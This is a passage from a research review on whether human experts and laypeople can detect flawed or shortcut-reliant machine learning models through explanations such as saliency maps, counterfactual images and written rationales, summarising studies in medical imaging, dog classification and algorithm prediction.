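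Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022), in *Are Metrics Enough?*, interviewed six subject-matter experts and seven data scientists at a large pharmaceutical company. The experts worked in fields such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance, and most regularly used regression models that others had built. They found error metrics insufficient for deciding whether to use a model, and said that technical presentations overwhelmed them and discouraged them from asking questions. They were more comfortable discussing a model's strengths and weaknesses when presenters used annotated charts and concrete cases. The experts were not asked to tell two models apart, but the interviews suggest that an unfamiliar chart could keep an expert from detecting a difference they would otherwise understand.

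## Experiments in which people look for a hidden flaw

After a hospital buys a diagnostic model, its staff may need to find out whether the model relies on a shortcut, but they usually have no sound model to compare it with. If a saliency map highlights the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist must judge it against her own idea of which areas matter, then decide whether the model or the map is wrong.

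Researchers usually plant a flaw in a model and record whether people reject it. Someone who distrusts every model would reject all the flawed ones, so researchers should also include sound models and check whether people accept them. The flawed model's predictions should also be right on the cases participants see. Otherwise, participants can reject it for its wrong answers without learning anything about the evidence it used.

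### Dog classifiers with planted defects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the predicted breed and a saliency map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

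All the models were copies of ResNet-50 that sorted dogs into ten breeds. One copy was sound. The researchers trained another on random labels and reset a third copy's top layer to random weights. They also tested the sound copy on breeds it had never seen. They trained the last copy to use a shortcut by giving each breed its own background in the training photographs, so that beagles always appeared in a canyon, Chihuahuas against a blue sky and Great Pyrenees in snow.

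Random labels, a reset layer and unfamiliar breeds all lead to wrong predictions, and participants rejected the models in these conditions. The median rating for the model with random labels was 1 or 2, depending on the type of map. Participants mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps.

The model with the shortcut was a better test of the maps. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so its predictions were presumably mostly right. The table compares its mean ratings with those of the sound model.

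| Saliency method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rejected this model less firmly than the others, and some still recommended it, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants could not identify defective models from the maps. The ratings seem to support a milder conclusion. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, participants rated the flawed model at least 1.5 points below the sound one, and most said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Only the Integrated Gradients maps were useless, because they made people doubt the sound model too, much as they had in González and colleagues' experiment with question-answering models.

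The experiment had no group without maps, so some of the suspicion may have come from the photographs. A participant who saw a dog pasted into an unlikely landscape could have guessed that the background mattered.

The maps did contain the information that participants needed. In a separate test, the researchers trained a classifier on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. It was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on them. The researchers then used 15 explanation methods to produce maps for each full picture and for its background alone. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the two maps ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

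### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Many real shortcuts are less obvious than the background in a photograph of a dog, which is one of the first things a person would check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They tested whether explanations could alert her to it.

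For one set of flawed models, they used hand X-rays from children and young people in five age groups, and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty group. Other models learned from a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images without the signal and added it:

$$SC = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \ne j\big)$$

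Here $x$ is an image, $x + c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that the signal accompanied in training. The score $SC$ is the chance that adding the signal switches the prediction to that class. The researchers called a model flawed if its score exceeded 0.85, and sound if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this check without saliency maps.

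The researchers then measured how similar the maps looked, using an index where they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table shows the results for plain gradients on the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's map, signal present, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Flawed model's map against sound model's map, signal present | 0.51 | 0.48 |
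| Flawed model's map against sound model's map, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.28 |

When the tag was in the image, the flawed model's map highlighted it fairly well. But the sound model's map scored 0.56 against the ideal map on the same images, even though that model did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. The maps failed on the blurred background even though the researchers knew where to look, perhaps because a blur has no distinct object to highlight.

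A person who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her to the flaw. The two models' maps looked rather different, with a similarity of 0.37, but she has only one of the models. Even with both, she would need to know that a flaw caused the difference, and Watson and colleagues' X-ray networks produced different maps although nobody had planted a flaw in any of them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) rates some explanation methods more favourably, but it does so by comparing explanations of models with and without a shortcut, which someone with a single model cannot do.

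Other kinds of explanation also depend on the user already suspecting the flaw. In TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to that concept, so a user who doesn't think of tags won't test for them. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a chosen test image. They can reveal that tagged images matter only if the user chooses a test image with a tag and notices that the top-ranked images have one too. The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the method did not work for stripes or blur.

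Suspicion also changes which cases a person looks at. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays have the tag, a random batch of 20 contains none about 36% of the time. Someone who suspects the tag can pick out tagged images and ask for the explanation for the class they think the tag predicts.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

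| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues looked for clear rejection of the flawed model, and found it only among people who had both the warning and TCAV. But people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the sound model, whether or not they had the warning. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious of both models without making them better at telling the two apart. A small shift in opinion can also move a median on a five-point scale by a whole point. The argument that an unsuspected shortcut is harder to find therefore depends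 more on how the explanation methods work than on these ratings.

### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

Few of these participants needed special knowledge to judge a dog classifier. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested people trained in the model's task. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

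Clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without help and the next six with a model's predictions. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the predictions came from a standard model for three of the six and from a systematically biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a blatantly biased "pneumonia" model. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and other areas outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that the team had expected clinicians to notice such maps and ignore the predictions.

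The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without help. The table combines figures from The Hospitalist and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* and shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.2 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the standard model, those who saw heat maps did 1.5 points better. If clinicians had recognised the bias from the maps, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model than with the standard one.

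However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Each group read nearly 700 cases with the biased model. If each case counts as one observation, the margin of error on the 2.2 points is about five points either way, so the maps may have recovered as many as seven of the 11 points that clinicians lost, or none.

These models were not matched in accuracy. The biased model's reasoning was less sensible, and it was also less accurate on the affected cases, since many patients over 80 with respiratory failure do not have pneumonia. Most of the clinicians' loss of accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Even without understanding the heat maps, they could have noticed that the predictions conflicted with the symptoms and laboratory results, but they mostly did not act on that either.

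The study measured diagnoses, however, so it would not show whether a clinician found a heat map strange but still followed the prediction. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, so for them this was an unsuspected flaw. Jabbour also pointed out that clinicians have to understand what kind of information a heat map conveys before it can help them. The participants had a median age of 34 and were clinicians who decide on treatment. Radiologists, who look at X-rays all day, might have noticed more easily that something was wrong.

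In an accompanying editorial, Khera and colleagues attribute the result to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgement. They expect time pressure in real hospitals to make this bias worse. The finding matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it.

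Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The improvement from adding the heat maps was not statistically significant.

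*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the nearest follow-up to Jabbour's study, tested a system that withholds potentially harmful predictions instead of asking clinicians to find them. In the experiment, 259 clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with respiratory failure. Some worked alone, some saw all of the predictions from a model similar to Jabbour's, and some saw only the predictions that the system did not withhold. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that the patient has. The experiment did not test heat maps, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Jabbour's result about them.

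### A system that could not see colour

A written explanation might be easier to understand than a heat map. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in a sentence. The researchers gave the systems some pictures in greyscale, but always showed participants the pictures in colour. They kept only questions that a system had answered correctly when the picture was in colour and wrongly when it was in greyscale.

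The explanations often hid the fault. One system, asked what season a greyscale photograph showed, replied that it was autumn because the trees were green and the grass was dry. The system could not have seen any green, but language models learn which colours usually go with which objects, so they can name a likely colour even when the picture has none.

The 160 participants were crowdworkers with normal colour vision. Half saw only the answers and half also saw the explanations. For each question, they rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The table gives some of the mean ratings for greyscale pictures, first from people who saw only the answers and then from people who also saw the explanations.

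| System and type of picture | Colours | Shapes | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLX-GPT, computer-generated | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.08 → 2.95 | 1.68 → 2.13 |
| Uni-NLX, computer-generated | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.89 | 1.91 → 2.21 |
| NLX-GPT, photographs | 1.73 → 2.36 | 2.23 → 2.70 | 1.64 → 1.96 |
| PJ-X, photographs | 1.71 → 2.25 | 2.08 → 2.53 | 1.60 → 1.88 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours, which the systems could not do. People who saw no explanations rated colour a little lower than shape, presumably because many questions were about colour and the systems answered them wrongly.

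Some evidence suggests that explanations helped people locate the fault. With explanations, the gap between the ratings for shape and colour on the computer-generated pictures grew from 0.39 to 1.02 points for NLX-GPT, and from 0.47 to 0.62 for Uni-NLX. On the photographs, it shrank slightly for both systems. Sieker and colleagues call the evidence of better diagnosis weak, which seems fair, although the result for NLX-GPT on computer-generated pictures is hard to dismiss.

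The design made a lasting fault difficult to spot. Each participant rated 32 questions that mixed different systems, kinds of picture, and colour and greyscale versions, so nobody could build up experience of one broken system. Accuracy was also as unmatched as it could be, because every greyscale answer was wrong and every colour answer was right. Participants noticed this difference and rated the greyscale answers low and the colour answers high, with or without explanations. The systems were small by current standards, and a newer one might describe its input differently.

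### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

In the best-known success, the flaw was visible in the model itself. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors could read it as a set of graphs because it was a generalised additive model, the type Rosenberger and colleagues later used for bicycle hire. It predicted about as well as a random forest, which is far harder to read.

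The model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors would find this surprising, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. If a hospital used the model to decide which patients could safely go home, it might deny asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

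No accuracy test on similar data could have exposed this flaw. The test patients came from the same hospitals, so those with asthma also died less often, as the model predicted. A doctor who saw only the predictions and outcomes would have found no errors that revealed the flaw. This flaw is the closest in this section to a difference between two equally accurate models, because a version without the asthma term might be about as accurate overall but predict very different risks for these patients.

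By 2015, however, Caruana and colleagues already had reason to suspect a flaw involving asthma. In the 1990s, researchers had trained a program on the same data to produce explicit rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk. They had also trained a more accurate neural network but decided against using it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. The graphs also showed patterns that the earlier rule had not pointed to, such as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the same kind of early treatment could explain. An expert who disagrees with one of these graphs can redraw or remove it without changing the others.

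### Dermatologists and altered photographs

Image classifiers have no such graphs, so *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual images. A counterfactual image is a real image altered just enough to make the classifier give a different answer. A person can compare the two versions to see what the classifier responds to.

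Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, contrast counterfactual images with highlighting, and point out that the important information in medical images often lies in texture and structure. A saliency map can highlight an area of skin, but the reader still has to guess whether its colour, its texture or a hair across it mattered. A counterfactual image changes the property itself. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* applies the idea to photographs of the retina. The program makes a healthy eye look diseased by adding lesions, while the blood vessels and optic disc stay the same.

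DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. They used a generative model to alter photographs so that each classifier's melanoma score rose or fell, and dermatologists described what had changed. Some changes were in features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the whole photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

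Colour balance is a property of the whole photograph, so a saliency map, which highlights regions, could hardly have shown it. Adebayo and colleagues had found the same weakness with blurred backgrounds. The dermatologists also did not need to suspect colour balance beforehand, because the altered photographs showed them the change.

But the audit did not measure how reliably dermatologists find flaws, because the researchers had not planted any and so nobody knows how many were missed. It also had no comparison group using saliency maps. With this method, readers can only spot changes that the generative model is able to draw. The review that reported on the neurosurgeons also describes an experiment with 118 people, in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another highlighting method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and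 greater trust would be a bad result if the model were flawed.

### What the successful readers had

The clinicians in Jabbour's study knew enough medicine to see that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, but they could not see how the model behaved in general. Each clinician saw three biased cases, and each heat map showed where the model had found its evidence in one patient but not how that evidence affected the prediction. A reader of the pneumonia model could see the effect of asthma on every patient at once, and the direction of that effect revealed the flaw. A heat map highlighting "asthma" would have looked sensible. The dermatologists could also see the direction of effects, because the classifier rated each altered photograph as either more or less suspicious.

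The tasks also differed. Caruana's team and the dermatologists were studying the models, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to evaluate the model while diagnosing patients. Being asked to look for faults is probably not enough on its own, because Adebayo's participants were also evaluating models and had mixed results with maps of single images.

In both successes, medical knowledge helped by giving readers firm expectations against which to check the model. A crowdworker could have read the asthma graph just as easily, but might not have known that it was the wrong way round. The successful readers had better information, a different task and relevant training all at once, so we cannot tell from their results how much each contributed. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have clinicians audit the same flawed model with different kinds of explanation, along with a sound model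 to check for false alarms.

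## How expertise, prior beliefs and complexity affect detection

Researchers have studied the effects of complexity, correct explanations, prior beliefs and expertise separately. But most measured a related skill, such as predicting a model's output or spotting its errors, rather than whether people could tell two models apart.

### Complexity and fit with expectations

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that how easily people get to know a model depends on how simple its behaviour is to think about, not on how complicated its code is. They propose that people can accurately predict what an algorithm will do if and only if it is available, compact and aligned.

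An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, as popularity does when someone looks at a social media feed. It is compact if the person thinks of its behaviour as a single concept. An algorithm that uses several features can still be compact, since many people think of likes, views and shares as "engagement". An algorithm is aligned if it applies the concept as the person would, for example by labelling mostly the same posts as toxic.

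Popowski and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 American crowdworkers to one of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts. Participants studied a feed, practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and then made further predictions without feedback. They averaged 85% accuracy with the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% with the 20 that failed at least one, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others.

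The complexity of the software had little effect on how well people could predict it. People could predict an algorithm that used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rank posts by writing quality, but they reached no more than about 60% accuracy with one that just counted first-person pronouns. The pronoun rule is easy to apply, but few people think of it. Participants in González and colleagues' study had similar trouble with a question-answering model that followed a simple but unexpected rule. By the same reasoning, a radiologist looking at lungs might take a long time to discover that a model relies on a hospital marker.

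The evidence for the alignment condition is weaker than the evidence for availability and compactness. A person who applies the same concept as an algorithm in the same way will predict the algorithm well almost by definition. The researchers also made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody could have predicted. The algorithms that failed only the availability or compactness condition are more informative, because people could have predicted them accurately once they knew the rule.

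People who can predict an algorithm's choices can't necessarily tell it apart from another algorithm. About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right while describing an algorithm that had little or nothing in common with the real one. One reached 87% by always choosing the post with fewer words, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. On the posts that Popowski and colleagues used to test the likes algorithm, ranking by likes, replies, retweets or views always gave the same answer. Someone could therefore predict both a likes algorithm and a retweets algorithm perfectly on these posts without being able to tell them apart.

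Expectations also led people to see patterns that weren't there. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used likes, replies or similar counts. Experts have different expectations. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a doctor may see a cluster of symptoms as one disorder where a layperson sees several unrelated facts, so a model could be compact for the doctor but not for the layperson. They did not test this, since all their participants were ordinary social media users.

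### How correct an explanation has to be

An explanation can draw people's attention to a feature they would not otherwise think of, provided it points to the right place. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate the explanation has to be.

The researchers showed participants a jagged line on a graph and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would put it in. The answer depended on whether the line had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at one random position. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the relevant one. The researchers varied the heat map's horizontal position so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

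Each of the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw maps of only one level of correctness. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second 20 counted. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of heat maps | Mean accuracy of predictions | Participants who described the rule correctly |
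|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy fell significantly when the correctness of the maps dropped from 85% to 70% (p = 0.006). The effect of the drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further loss of ten points or more. They interpret this as a threshold below which making an explanation worse does not reduce accuracy further. But people with 70% correct maps were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further.

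A map that mostly covers the right region can therefore leave people with almost no idea of what a model does. Even completely correct maps helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who had them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the rest stayed near chance. Nine of the 23 described the wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned something they couldn't put into words, or found a way to use the map without understanding the rule. Researchers who judged people's ability to distinguish two models only by their written descriptions might overlook such participants.

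Participants were also poor judges of whether the maps had helped them. Among participants with 55% correct maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct maps.

This experiment was randomised, but it measured how well people predicted one simulated AI, and every group had some kind of map. Baer and colleagues also chose an abstract task so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. If a saliency map were slightly off, however, a radiologist might recognise the abnormality beside the highlighted area and mentally correct the map. That correction would be right only if the model had used the abnormality.

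### Belief bias

People can quickly judge whether an explanation is plausible by comparing it with what they already know, but they usually lack the information about the model needed to judge whether the explanation is faithful to it. They therefore tend to rely on their prior beliefs, and this belief bias leads them to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Judging a model by whether its explanation looks plausible is sometimes justified. If a faithful saliency map highlights the hospital marker, a radiologist is right to reject the model because the map looks wrong.

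Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tried to separate the two influences. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image classifiers on a scale from −2 to 2. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate and that each image was paired with a different classifier. Participants therefore believed they were judging equally accurate models, which is true of few other experiments.

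Han and colleagues used fictional classifiers and drew the saliency maps themselves. Some maps highlighted the feature an expert would use, and others highlighted something irrelevant. After explaining to participants what a faithfulness score meant, they gave each map either a very low score (such as 0.05) or a very high one (such as 0.95).

One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do and students generally don't. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught the students but not the doctors, so that the students had the expertise. The table shows how much the average recommendation rose when the map agreed with expert knowledge, and when it had a high faithfulness score. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after a correction for 36 tests.

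| Group and task | Agreement, when map faithful | Agreement, when map unfaithful | Faithfulness, when map agreed | Faithfulness, when map disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Taught students, butterflies | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Untaught doctors, butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with prior knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The claim about experts has good support. The clearest sign of belief bias is the 1.11 in the top row. Doctors knew that these maps had very low faithfulness scores, so the highlighted regions gave almost no evidence about the models, yet they still preferred models whose maps showed the right anatomy. The 1.81 beside it may just reflect good judgement, since a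 faithful map that highlights the wrong anatomy is a reason to reject a model.

The claim about laypeople is weaker. Students judging X-rays did not respond significantly to faithfulness or to agreement, and only one of the four faithfulness results for laypeople remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Doctors may have responded to faithfulness too. When the map agreed with their knowledge, a high faithfulness score raised their recommendation by 0.82, but this was not significant after the correction (p = 0.0026, against a threshold of about 0.0014 for 36 tests).

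The butterfly results suggest that knowledge of the task, rather than something about doctors as a group, produced the bias. Students who had just learned to tell the butterflies' sexes apart favoured the maps that agreed with expert knowledge, while doctors who had not learned to do this showed no such preference. After a short lesson in distinguishing monarchs from a similar species, both groups favoured the maps that agreed with what they had learned.

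The experiment measured trust, so it can't show how often doctors would identify which of two real models produced an explanation. But it suggests that if an unfaithful saliency method highlighted the lungs for both the marker-dependent X-ray model and the sound one, a doctor would probably approve of both, even if the screen showed a warning about the method.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

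Familiarity with the material greatly affects how well people recognise a model's errors, which is a different skill from judging its explanations. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers the decisions of a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, some Arabic and some from Kannada, a language of southern India. The network was about 96% accurate on both kinds. With each decision, participants saw three similar examples from the training data as an explanation, and rated whether the decision was correct.

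Participants accepted nearly all of the network's right answers for the familiar numerals and 90% for the Kannada numerals. They rejected 77% of its wrong answers for the familiar numerals, but only 43% for the Kannada ones. These percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. Ford and Keane suggest that people who know a script also know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit.

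The drop from 100% to 90% matters when errors are rare. Suppose the same rates applied to a model that was 95% accurate on 2,000 cases. Someone who knew the material would catch 77 of the 100 errors and wrongly object to about seven right answers, while someone who did not would catch 43 errors and wrongly object to about 189 right answers. The second person could hardly learn where the model fails, let alone how its failures differ from another model's, because most of the answers they objected to would be right. The rates might differ for such an accurate model, since 43% of the decisions in the experiment were wrong.

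The same people judged both scripts, so differences between groups can't explain the result. But because everyone saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether they helped. Participants missed most of the Kannada errors but still rated the explanations of them as fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5.

### Laypeople and physicians judging skin conditions

A larger and more recent study compared people with and without real medical training. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Xu and colleagues report on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with AI help. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists four kinds of help: a prediction alone, a prediction with similar images, a heat map, and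 a plain-language explanation from a large language model.

The written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more closely whether or not it was right. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, compared with a 14.6% reduction when wrong predictions came without an explanation. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

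Physicians improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with predictions alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. According to MIT's account, incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians. However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the persuasive effect decreases sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

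Training may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, because they did different tasks. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh* reports that laypeople only had to decide whether a mole might be cancerous, while physicians had to identify which of several diseases a patient had. It also reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Physicians often form a view first, so laypeople might rely on the AI somewhat less if they did the same.

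The participants decided whether to believe individual predictions and did not compare models. But being able to tell good advice from bad would also help anyone choosing between two equally accurate models in cases where they disagree. Laypeople given written explanations seem to have lacked this ability, since they followed right and wrong advice alike.

### Variation among clinicians

Averages for "experts" can hide large differences between people with the same job. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heat maps to show parts of earlier images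 that the model had rated as similar to the one being judged.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with explanations, though the second improvement was not statistically significant. When explanations were added, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Some of these changes were under half a day.

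The clinicians' comments suggest why the explanations helped some of them and not others. One of the two who improved most said that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their understanding. Another, whose error grew by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm after seeing the explanations and agreed with it on 69% of images, down from 97%. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so a clinician who relied on it less was likely to do worse.

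Nicolson and colleagues could not predict who would benefit from the explanations based on age, clinical experience or attitudes to AI. But with ten participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a fairly strong one. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the changes may reflect practice or chance.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) tested a larger sample of 76 dermatologists, who diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Among the 61 in the analysis of experience, the size of the gain again had almost no correlation with self-reported experience (−0.08).

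Length of experience may be too crude a measure of expertise. Sonographers normally estimate the age of a foetus from measurements such as head circumference, and none of the sonographers in the Oxford study had trained to judge it by eye. Ten years of taking measurements may not help someone decide whether one patch of an image resembles another.

### Whether experts must know what to look for

This suggests that expertise helps people tell two models apart only when the models differ on something experts have learned to look for. A radiologist would then be better than a layperson at distinguishing two X-ray models if one relied on the texture of the lung and the other on its outline, but not if the models differed only in how they reacted to image compression.

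In experiments with fingerprint experts and doctors, expertise did not carry over to unfamiliar material. Ford and Keane describe experiments in which fingerprint experts matched prints faster and more accurately than novices, but performed like novices when the images were upside-down faces. In Han's experiment, doctors responded to the content of X-ray maps but not to the content of butterfly maps, which they had no training to judge.

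But knowing what to look for is not enough. Jabbour's clinicians knew that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, yet heat maps that highlighted bones helped them little, if at all. Knowledge could also make differences harder to notice. An expert who sees the right anatomy highlighted in two maps may stop there and miss that one of the models works differently, whereas a layperson with no expectations might look more closely at small differences between them. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

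The argument may also be wrong that only experts can notice such differences. The dermatologists who audited melanoma classifiers noticed that some classifiers responded to the colour balance of the whole photograph, which dermatologists do not use to diagnose cancer. The altered photographs made the change easy to see, so a layperson might have noticed it too, but would not have known that colour balance should be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Training may therefore matter less for noticing that two models differ than for judging whether the difference is a reason to prefer one of them.

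Researchers could test this argument directly by giving radiologists and laypeople the same pairs of equally accurate models. The models in some pairs would differ in how they use lung texture, and those in other pairs would differ in how they respond to compression. If the argument is right, radiologists should detect the lung texture differences better than laypeople do, but not the compression differences.

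## Expert judgement of recommendations and weather forecasts

A diagnostic model gives a radiologist only one label for each X-ray, and another equally accurate model usually gives the same one. People have much more to look at when a film site's algorithm produces a ranked list or a weather model produces a series of maps.

Suppose two algorithms each recommend ten films to a user who would enjoy six from either list. Both score 60%, but one list might consist of sequels to a film she has just watched while the other ranges from silent comedies to documentaries. The score doesn't reflect how familiar or varied the films are. Rain forecasts with the same score can differ in even more ways. A map of 256 by 256 kilometres, divided into one-kilometre squares, contains 65,536 rain rates, and two models could predict different rates for nearly every square and still have the same average error.

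A single case may therefore be enough to show a difference, whereas the radiologist in the earlier example needed 74 X-rays for a 95% chance of seeing one disagreement. But to tell two models apart, a person has to notice something that recurs in one model's maps, such as showers that usually look too smooth, because even a single model's maps differ from day to day.

### Lists of recommended films

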